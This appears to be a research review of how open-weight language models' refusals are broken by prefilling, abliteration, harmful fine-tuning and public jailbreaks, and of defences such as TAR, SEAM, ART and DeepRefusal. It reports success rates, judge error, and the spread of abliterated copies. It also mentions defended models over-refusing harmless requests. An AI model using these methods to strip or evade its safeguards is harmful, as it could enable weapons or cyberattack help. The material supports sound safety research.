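| Test | gpt-oss-safeguard alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Both agree on the same answer |
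|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, any kind | 95.5% | 100% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, best kind | 87.7% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, opening in the reasoning, any kind | 40.2% | 84.4% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning in use, no opening, any kind | 7.8% | 46.9% | 0.6% |

Qwen3-Next Thinking would have looked nearly as vulnerable as the other models if either judge had been used alone. It appears resistant partly because both judges had to label the same answer harmful. The last row gives a reason to require both. Qwen3Guard labeled at least one answer harmful for almost half of the plain requests to gpt-oss-120b. The other judge did so for far fewer, which suggests that many of Qwen3Guard's labels there were wrong.

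The baseline also shows that the two judges together can rarely have mistaken a refusal for a harmful answer. Qwen3-Next Thinking produced 20,585 answers to plain requests, and both judges rated the same answer harmful for only one of the 179 requests. Misjudged ordinary refusals therefore can't explain the high rates with prefilling.

Errors on prefilled answers are a more serious concern because these answers may sound compliant without giving real help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six other automated judges with human labels, including on 330 answers with no outright refusals. On those answers, the best judge wrongly accepted 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks. More than a third of the answers that another judge accepted were failures according to the human labels.

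If the two FAR.AI judges wrongly accepted 3% of prefilled answers, and their errors were independent, the any-kind success rate would be 97% even for a model that never gave real help. With five attempts, the same error rate would produce a success rate of 14%. To reach 90% in five attempts through error alone, the judges would have to be wrong about roughly 37% of the answers. The best-kind figures are therefore much stronger evidence than the any-kind figures, even though they are lower.

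Automated judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a set of three automated judges with human labels on 600 answers. The judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones overall and 33% of the successful ones in biology. If the FAR.AI judges had similar weaknesses, requiring them to agree would have made the best-kind figures too low.

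### What kind of help the answers gave

A judge model can recognise an answer that looks specific and usable, but may miss a wrong quantity or step. Struppek and colleagues did not check the harmful answers for factual accuracy, but they expect most to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. The ability tests make that plausible for models that kept their reasoning, but less plausible for gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning stage empty.

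The requests were also fairly easy, as most asked for general information and needed little reasoning. The team did not test specialised technical problems, such as how to carry out a particular chemical conversion under given conditions, and notes that both success rates and quality could differ on them. Someone who already has the general knowledge might need a model mainly for such problems. Missing reasoning could harm those answers more than it did on the mathematics test, because a single wrong step may ruin a long procedure and the user may have no correct answer to check it against.

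## Tests of models trained to keep refusing

Developers can train a model to withstand prefilling, fine-tuning or abliteration. Researchers proposed the following three methods in 2024 and 2025. One addresses shallow refusals by training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then return to a refusal. The other two address harmful fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during training so that the model keeps refusing after actual harmful fine-tuning. SEAM (short for "self-destructive language model") arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model.

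A good result is stronger evidence that a defence works if the test was adaptive, meaning that the attacker knew how the defence worked and changed the attack to suit it. Anyone with an open-weight model can do the same. In a fixed test, researchers run only standard attacks that take no account of the defence.

### Training a model to return to a refusal

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* further trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 256 examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. It cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to continue with the refusal. The resulting text is incoherent because it starts giving instructions and then abruptly declines. Ordinary training data contains almost no such text.

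The team minimised the average of

α × [−log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−log P(y′ | x′)],

where x′ is a harmless request and y′ is the original model's answer to it. The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. The second term keeps its ordinary answers from changing. In half of the safety examples k was 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The team set α to 0.2.

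After this training, the model differed much more from its base model at later positions in a harmful answer. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the team's 330 harmful instructions.

| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |

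The training slightly reduced performance in ordinary use. A judge preferred the model's answers to an older OpenAI model's 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

The prefilling test closely resembled the training, since both used the first tokens of harmful answers and the test lengths fell within the range covered in training. The test was therefore not adaptive, and the large improvement may not extend to other kinds of opening. Attacks succeeded only half as often as before with optimised text, which is a harder test because a program searches for wording that makes a compliant opening more likely.

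Xie and colleagues later separated the effect of the harmful openings from that of extra safety data. They trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on the same requests, one with ordinary refusals and the other with the harmful openings added.

| Llama 3 8B | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Extra refusal training | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Extra refusal training with harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% |

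Almost all of the protection against prefilling comes from the harmful openings in the training examples. Three other model families showed the same pattern, and on Llama 2 7B, training on the extra refusals without harmful openings raised the success rate of prefilling attacks from 30.1% to 64.5%. Recovery training did little to protect against removal of the refusal direction. The model had learned to start refusing at more positions in the answer, apparently through much the same internal mechanism as before.

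Harmful fine-tuning still worked on the Princeton and Google DeepMind team's model, although in several cases less well than on the original. The team also tested a separate penalty that limits changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens during fine-tuning, which was far more effective. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests with the penalty and 88.9% without it. A company that sells fine-tuning can apply this penalty when customers fine-tune its models, but someone who fine-tunes downloaded weights can leave it out, so for open-weight models the protection has to be in the weights themselves.

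### Simulating the attack during training

A tamper-resistant safeguard is training meant to keep refusals, or missing capabilities, in place after other people modify the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR by attacking the model repeatedly while they trained it. Starting from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, each round has three steps:

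1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful data for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the attacked copy has become.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would leave the copy safer.

If θ stands for the weights, the quantity to minimise is

λ₁ × (average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ).

For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss L_TR is a preference loss. It is low when the attacked copy still favours a refusal over a harmful answer. The second loss, L_retain, protects general ability. It is the sum of the usual next-token loss on harmless text and the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and their values before TAR training.

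Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so they can calculate the gradient on the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original. This avoids calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of dozens of training steps, which would take a lot of computation.

How long the resistance lasted depended on the choice of loss. In experiments on dangerous knowledge, the team first tried to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible. The model learned to raise that loss sharply for only the first few steps of an attack, a weakness similar to that of shallow refusals, and the attacker then quickly recovered. When the team instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text, the resistance lasted through the whole simulated attack.

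TAR was much better at blocking access to biosecurity knowledge than at preserving refusals. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, Llama 3 8B with TAR averaged 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for the model without a safeguard. To test refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the model in five ways and then tried jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, which is a large loss for an improvement of less than nine percentage points in refusals.

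The tests were partly adaptive. During development, when the team found an attack that broke an intermediate version of the model, it added that attack to the tests. Many of the final attacks used data or settings that the training had not included, and the model was less resistant to some of these, including methods that train only a small set of added weights. However, every attack involved fine-tuning, by default for 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues say they aimed to stop fine-tuning, not jailbreak prompts.

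### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that safeguards such as TAR only make attacks harder. As long as training on harmful data still moves the weights towards harmful behaviour, an attacker can succeed by using more data or larger update steps. Their method, SEAM, is therefore designed to make training on harmful data destroy the model's general ability.

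The central term compares two gradients. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM minimises their cosine similarity:

L_trap = (g_harm · g_benign) / (‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_benign‖)

Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient. If an attacker takes a small step of size η against g_harm, the loss on harmless answers changes by approximately

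−η × (g_harm · g_benign).

If the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so the step makes the model worse at harmless tasks. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine is −0.8, a step that cuts the harmful loss by 0.01 raises the harmless loss by about 0.008.

A short attack might finish before much damage has built up. Wang and colleagues therefore add an unlearning term, which raises the starting loss on harmful answers so that the attacker needs more steps. A third term trains the model on refusals to the same requests. The full loss is

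L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × L_trap.

Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so the team estimates these derivatives by comparing gradients at two nearby sets of weights.

Wang and colleagues report that SEAM models stay mostly safe under light fine-tuning and become useless to the attacker under heavy fine-tuning. They gave the attacker full control over settings such as the learning rate, but took the attacker's harmful examples from the same collection as the defender's. This probably favours the defence, because SEAM depends on how well the defender's examples predict the gradient of the attacker's data.

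SEAM's design also limits its trap to attacks that take training steps against the harmful gradient. The trap does not work against prefilling, which involves no training, or abliteration, which edits the weights by a direct calculation.

### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined several case studies and cautioned against relying too heavily on current safeguards. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) cite that work as evidence that simple variations in fine-tuning can defeat the safeguards. They also ask whether an attacker needs fine-tuning at all, since the pretrained model already contains much of the harmful knowledge.

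The researchers trained SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Plain | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Plain | 5% | 10% | 97% |
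| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Plain | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

SEAM made the model refuse plain requests more often but hardly protected it from abliteration. On HarmBench, the success rate against the SEAM model rose from 1% without an attack to 10% with prefilling and 93% with abliteration. TAR resisted abliteration best on all three sets.

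In the abliteration column, a request counts as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, while the other columns are based on one attempt. To see how much the extra attempts contributed, Kuo and colleagues also chose the most promising versions in advance, using separate requests.

| Versions tried per request | SEAM, BeaverTails | SEAM, AdvBench | TAR, BeaverTails | TAR, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
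| 1 | 58% | 84% | 6% | 30% |
| 10 | 70% | 96% | 15% | 52% |
| 96 | 73% | 96% | 26% | 68% |

For SEAM on these two sets, one well-chosen edit was enough for the attack to succeed on most requests. The BeaverTails result for TAR is much weaker evidence that the attack worked. One edit raised the rate only from 5% to 6%. With 96 attempts, a judge that mistook about 0.3% of refusals for harmful answers could produce a rate of 26% from those errors alone.

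*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a separate evaluation, also argues for testing safeguards against people who never fine-tune. It covers three open-weight models, including a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard.

### How well TAR really did

Kuo and colleagues report inconsistent results for TAR. Their main results give a 33% success rate for abliteration on HarmBench, while two other tables give 77% for what should be the same search over 96 versions. The higher figure is more plausible because ten versions picked at random succeeded on 59% of requests, and a full search that includes those ten can't do worse. The AdvBench figures differ less, with 62% in one place and 68% in another.

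The HarmBench baseline is also strange. The TAR model gave harmful answers to 29% of plain requests, four times the plain model's rate, but to only 4% and 5% on the other two sets. Kuo and colleagues don't explain this, and they summarize the rates without an attack as below 10%. Either TAR training weakened some refusals or something went wrong in that test.

The choice of judge may matter even more. In a later experiment that used BeaverTails requests and a different judge, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, up from 26%. The success rate also rose to 99% for the plain model and 98% for SEAM. TAR still resisted better than both, but by a much smaller margin.

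TAR's resistance came with more refusals of harmless requests and a loss of knowledge. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with TAR refused 2.4% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for the plain model and 2.6% for SEAM. The smallest Llama model trained with TAR refused 5.4%. The loss of knowledge was more serious. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the plain model scored 68.0%, SEAM 63.0% and TAR 47.4%.

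Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists abliteration because it keeps the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart. They base this on two-dimensional plots, which can hide much of the activations' structure. Given the MMLU score, another possible reason is that the model is damaged and so gives fewer answers that a judge would accept as harmful help. Their version of TAR also simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original, so the results may not apply exactly to Tamirisa and colleagues' models.

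### Why prefilling looks weak here

In Kuo and colleagues' test, prefilling raised the success rate on the plain Llama 3.1 8B by only 4 to 7 percentage points. In the FAR.AI study, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 93.3% of requests to the same model. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from very different attacks.

Kuo and colleagues used one fixed, generic opening for every request and allowed one attempt. For their best-kind figure, Struppek and colleagues allowed five attempts, with openings prepared for each request. The number of attempts explains part of the gap. If each attempt had an independent 11% chance of success, the plain model's rate on HarmBench, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 44% of the time.

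The content of the opening probably explains much of the rest. In the FAR.AI study, openings that expressed only general agreement worked far less often than the most effective kinds. Xie and colleagues' test also supports this explanation. When the opening was harmful text, prefilling succeeded 86.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model Kuo and colleagues tested.

The requests and judges also differed. Kuo and colleagues used older request sets and a single classifier that saw the request and answer together. The FAR.AI team used requests about weapons and malicious code, and required two judges to agree. The two sets of models overlapped little beyond Llama 3.1 8B. Kuo and colleagues tested small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, while the FAR.AI team included systems with hundreds of billions of parameters.

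Even the generic opening worked much better on some models. It raised the success rate on a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%, compared with 16% for abliteration. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that better openings could succeed more often, and neither study tried openings written for each request on a model with SEAM or TAR. The low prefilling success rates that Kuo and colleagues report therefore don't show that either safeguard stops prefilling.

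### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which applies TAR's idea to a different attack. During training, ART finds the layer where removing the refusal direction helps harmful answers most, makes that edit in a copy, and adjusts the weights so that the edited copy becomes worse at producing harmful text. The loss is

−γ₁ × log(edited model's loss on harmful answers) + γ₂ × (unedited model's loss on refusals).

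The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on BeaverTails requests, using the second judge.

| Model | Abliteration | Abliteration, with ART | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.0% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| SEAM | 98.0% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| TAR | 83.0% | 67.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise ART's benefit as a reduction of 10% to 20%. The reduction was often larger against abliteration alone, reaching 44 points on a small Gemma model, but at least 49% of requests still succeeded in every case. ART did not protect the plain model against fine-tuning. It also raised the plain Gemma model's refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%, although refusals fell when the team added ART to TAR.

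SEAM did surprisingly badly against fine-tuning, the attack it was built to stop. The attacker's data was 90% harmless, and SEAM had been trained on a different set of harmful examples. Either factor could have weakened the defense. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the fine-tuned SEAM model kept its general ability, so some of the harmful answers may have come from a model that had lost much of it.

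Xie and colleagues' method, DeepRefusal, trains the model to refuse while parts of its refusal mechanism are missing. At random layers and tokens, it replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (r · h) r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The model must then produce a refusal from the altered activations, in some examples after a harmful opening as well. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate for removing the refusal direction to 0.2% and for prefilling to 0.4%.

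Both parts of the training were necessary. Without the harmful openings, prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time. With a removal probability of 0.3 during training, an attacker who removed the direction still succeeded on 73.5% of requests, while a probability of 0.5 reduced this to 3.3%. Higher probabilities also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a set of 200 that models tend to refuse by mistake, the refusal rate was 20.0% with no removal, 28.5% at a probability of 0.5 and 49.5% at 1.

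Xie and colleagues adapted their tests to the defence more than most researchers did. They recalculated the refusal direction on the defended model and tried three other ways of finding a direction, none of which succeeded on more than 1.3% of requests to Llama 3 8B. But removing the direction still worked 36.9% of the time on Llama 2 7B, and an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded 73.5% of the time on a Mistral model. They did not test fine-tuning.

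DeepRefusal's results look far better than ART's, but the tests differed. Kuo and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any of dozens of edits worked, whereas Xie and colleagues report results separately for each way of finding a direction. DeepRefusal also trains the model to produce a refusal after the direction is removed, while ART only makes harmful text less likely. A fair comparison would run the same broad search on both, followed by fine-tuning.

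Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusals. Work such as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) aims to remove that knowledge by filtering the training data.

### Making the decision explicit

*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead accepts that the start of an answer strongly influences the rest. The model assesses what the user wants, writes down a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. The method mainly targets harmful requests that a user spreads over several harmless-looking messages.

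One version of the training needs no judge because each training conversation is already labeled as harmful or not. The reward is 1 if the model's final decision matches the label and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. On Llama 3.1 8B, this training raised the average share of safe responses across five sets of conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. It helped less against attacks written by people, where the share rose from 38.0% to 58.5%. The share of harmless requests refused also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another.

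The attacks followed fixed scripts, and the developers list adaptive attackers as an open limitation. In their experiments, overwriting the model's decision could make its reply more or less safe, although training made replies harder to sway. This matters for open-weight models because someone who controls the generation loop can write the decision for the model or leave out the system prompt used to request one.

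## Released models: independent tests and copies with refusals removed

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far on small models in the laboratory. Someone who downloads a model gets the version its developer released or a copy that another user has altered. In 2026, outside testers found that two leading open-weight models refused nearly all direct requests for harmful help but complied with nearly all of them after an attack. By then, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed thousands of model copies with refusals removed.

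### Tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, published in May 2026. The model refused every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The team then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API. In the table, "system message" means the standing instructions that come before the conversation.

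| Attack | What the attacker has to control | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | User's message | 15 minutes | 100% |
| New jailbreak prompt | User's message and system message | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilling | Both messages and the opening of the answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Only the third attack required control over the start of the answer, which DeepSeek's API allowed. The first needed only an ordinary message and worked at least as well. The test is therefore mainly evidence that the model's refusals were weak against prompts, which would be a problem even if the weights had never been published. Because they were published, DeepSeek cannot fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

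The public jailbreak, which had circulated on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on V4-Pro without changes. Either DeepSeek didn't train V4-Pro to resist it or the training failed.

FAR.AI's post doesn't report how many requests the team tested, how many times it tried each one or how it judged the answers. Such details have changed the results of other studies so much that these rates can't be ranked against those for other models. But they are unlikely to explain a jump from zero to almost 100%, provided the team judged direct requests and attacks the same way. Struppek and colleagues also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

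Hosting a model makes strong protection against jailbreaks possible, but the level of protection also varies widely between providers. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four hosted models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the team found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The team did break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the estimated costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

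The most recent Kimi result depends more directly on control of generation. The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had filtered cyber-related material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026. FAR.AI tested the model that month. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and with up to 99.4% when the testers wrote the opening of its answer. FAR.AI's earlier prefilling study found a similar gap in the older Kimi-K2-Thinking, although the two tests may have counted successes differently.

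Prompts alone can also get past the refusals of Kimi models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K2.6 by interfering with its system instructions. The model then produced material on weapons, cyberattacks and assassinations. The process took a week. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* adds that Mindgard also jailbroke Kimi K3 Swarm, but did not establish whether the information about biological weapons or assassinations would work. Moonshot told the BBC that it was reviewing the findings. Neither report gives a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably these jailbreaks work.

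### A government evaluation of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to release its weights. They mainly assessed what the model could do in cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. In the second test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

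Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of work. The assessment doesn't mention a jailbreak, so the refusal training apparently didn't cover these tasks, at least in this setting, and a user wouldn't have to remove any refusals first. Leaving them out may have been partly deliberate, because security researchers also write exploits to show that a flaw is real.

The comparison with the US models measures ability rather than willingness to help. The institutes switched off those models' external safeguards to find the most they could do, but the public gets the models with the safeguards on.

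The results also show whether the help works, because an exploit either takes control of the program or fails. By this measure, Kimi K3 gave an attacker real but limited help. The test could overstate or understate that help. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real target because it had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attack. However, the institutes ran only a small selection of their tests, and they call the results preliminary.

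### Comparing open and hosted models

A test of one model can't show whether open-weight models as a group refuse less than hosted ones. Several organisations have compared larger numbers of models as their developers released them, but they used different rules for what counts as part of the model.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models in September 2025. The guardrail score in ADL's *Safety Divide* combines how often a model refused, how often it evaded its safety rules and how often it gave harmful content. Scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Google's Gemma 3 to 84 for Microsoft's Phi-4, according to Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025).

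The prompts asked for antisemitic arguments as well as practical information, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model helps with weapons. Models gave specific details in 44% of cases when asked for the addresses of synagogues in one city and the nearest gun shops. Each address is public and harmless on its own, and the ADL was testing whether a model would detect the danger in combining them.

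Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a broader comparison called the Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). The index uses five evaluations and covers harms that almost everyone condemns. It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more, but a model that refused everything would lose points for not answering the harmless ones.

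Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own services. It runs open-weight models locally without any separate safety classifiers, because a motivated user could do the same. This can favour hosted models even when the refusal training is equally good. For example, if a hosted model and an open one each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the hosted model's provider adds a filter that catches half of the rest, the hosted model would appear to refuse 95%.

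That is a fair comparison of what a user can get from each model, but a poor measure of how well the developers trained them. It may also make open-weight models look safer than they are. One of the five evaluations tests whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques, but a person with the weights can also edit the model. The index is therefore most useful for choosing a model to deploy, and less informative about what someone determined to misuse an open-weight model could do.

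### Requests from a declared terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, has run the most detailed comparison of original and altered models. It published a pilot benchmark in July 2026 and a larger edition in October.

The pilot used only prompts, each a single question with no jailbreak, follow-up or second attempt. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), the organisation's account of the pilot for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, covers nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal but then gave the content. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases would have counted those responses as safe.

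The team asked for the same content while stating different purposes. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user said they wanted to cause harm and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Two of the 27 models were copies with their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If the overall rates include these copies and every model received the same number of each kind of prompt, the copies account for about 7 percentage points of each rate. The other 25 models would then have complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of requests in which the user claimed to be a researcher. Claiming to be a researcher would therefore have raised compliance by a larger factor in the unaltered models than the published averages suggest.

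The pilot also compared the models' answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar amount of time. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the search results. Nine gave instructions that the team considered technically accurate and ready to use. This test is stricter than checking whether an answer looks harmful, but one such answer was enough for a model to be counted.

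The organisation tested 162 models for the October edition and ranked 134 of them, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports 627 requests. These were probably 209 requests, each made three times with a different stated purpose, because ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, drawing on a WIRED report, describes three rounds of more than 200.

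Of the 134 ranked models, 81 failed and only two, both from Anthropic, passed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* explains that a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on a scale that measures how consistently it refuses and gives more weight to more severe subjects.

The first rule is very strict. Suppose 200 of the requests concerned mass-casualty subjects, and a grader mistook, on average, one refusal in 200 for a complete answer. About 63% of models that refused every request would still fail. The share of models that failed is therefore weak evidence of how much help a typical model gives.

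Other results are harder to attribute to grading errors. LBC reports that 41 models gave at least four answers that a terrorist could use without further information. In the invented example, only about 2% of models would reach four through grading errors alone. LBC also reports that 24 models gave a complete answer to a user who claimed to be a terrorist intending mass harm.

Across all requests, such a user got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, compared with 16.9% for a user who claimed to be a safety researcher. Both rates are far lower than in the pilot, but the models, requests and perhaps the grading had changed, so the drop isn't evidence that models improved between July and October. In both editions, an unverified claim had a large effect, and anyone can make one to a hosted model as easily as to a downloaded one.

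CBS News says that open-weight and hosted models scored similarly, but ENTER.CO says that the big companies' closed models did better on average. The safest models in the pilot included Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. Until someone alters an open-weight model, its developer's choices seem to matter more than whether the weights are public.

Altering the model removes that advantage. The organisation also tested 13 abliterated models, whose makers had edited the weights to cancel the refusal direction, and all 13 failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 originally and about 3 after abliteration, a drop too large for a few misjudged answers to explain. The original Falcon3-7B scored 99 and refused to help with a fake charity for a terrorist group, while an abliterated copy supplied 12 tactics.

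The overall compliance rates probably exclude the 13 copies. If the copies had been among the 134 ranked models and complied with nearly everything, they alone would have raised the rate for a declared terrorist to almost 10%. The actual rate was just under 2%, so it seems to describe models with their refusals intact.

The October benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether a person could act on the answer. The fall from 97 to 3 shows that the refusals had gone, but an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may still give wrong or incomplete instructions.

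### How many altered copies are available

The number of abliterated models on Hugging Face grew from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), an academic study with a broader scope, mapped how models on platforms such as Hugging Face derive from one another and from harmful datasets. It then used a small set of labelled examples to train a program that found more than 11,000 uncensored models.

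| Date | What the count includes | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 | WXXI News |
| August 2025 | Uncensored models found by a trained program | Over 11,000 | *Consiglieres in the Shadow* |
| May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 | WXXI News |
| Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertised as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 | CBS News |
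| By October 2026 | Hugging Face results for the search term "abliterated" | Over 8,000 | CBS News |

The rows measure different things. The broader counts are larger because they also include models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning or by merging with other models. The figures of 600, 6,000 and 8,000 are the most comparable because they all concern abliteration. They suggest a tenfold rise between 2024 and May 2026 and a further rise of about a third by October. Some of that growth may reflect the growth of Hugging Face or wider use of the word "abliteration" as a label.

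Tech Against Terrorism found that the average time between a model's release and the appearance of an abliterated copy also fell, from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three, according to ENTER.CO. In one case, the organisation found copies advertised as abliterated versions of an Alibaba model within a day of the model's release. It ran one on a laptop and got answers about a biological toxin and explosives.

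Automated tools probably explain much of the change. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* reports that Financial Times journalists used one such tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The tool's developer claimed that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Google responded that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

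*Guardrails Under Test* says that abliteration is uncertain to work on frontier models and can damage a model's performance. Someone had already demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but when the article appeared it wasn't publicly known whether it would work on the newest releases. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too large for an individual to run at home, but a company with enough hardware could host an altered copy for anyone to use.

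### What counts and downloads leave out

Several repositories can hold the same edited model in different file formats or compressed to different sizes, so a count of repositories can overstate the number of distinct models. A label such as "uncensored" also doesn't prove that the edit worked. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) therefore examined 8,608 Hugging Face repositories to identify altered models and then tested selected ones on unsafe prompts.

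Download counts are even harder to interpret. If the tool developer's figures are right, the altered models averaged about 3,700 downloads each, but a few popular models could account for most of them. One person can download a model many times, and automated systems download models too. The counts can also understate use, because a single download can supply a service with thousands of users, and people who alter a model on their own computer may never appear in the figures.

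A download doesn't show how someone will use the model. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusals can obstruct lawful military work, because soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. The paper measures refusals in 31 public models and abliterates a military one. NPR lists other legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of attacks. It also found several people on X who said they used abliterated models to generate pornography.

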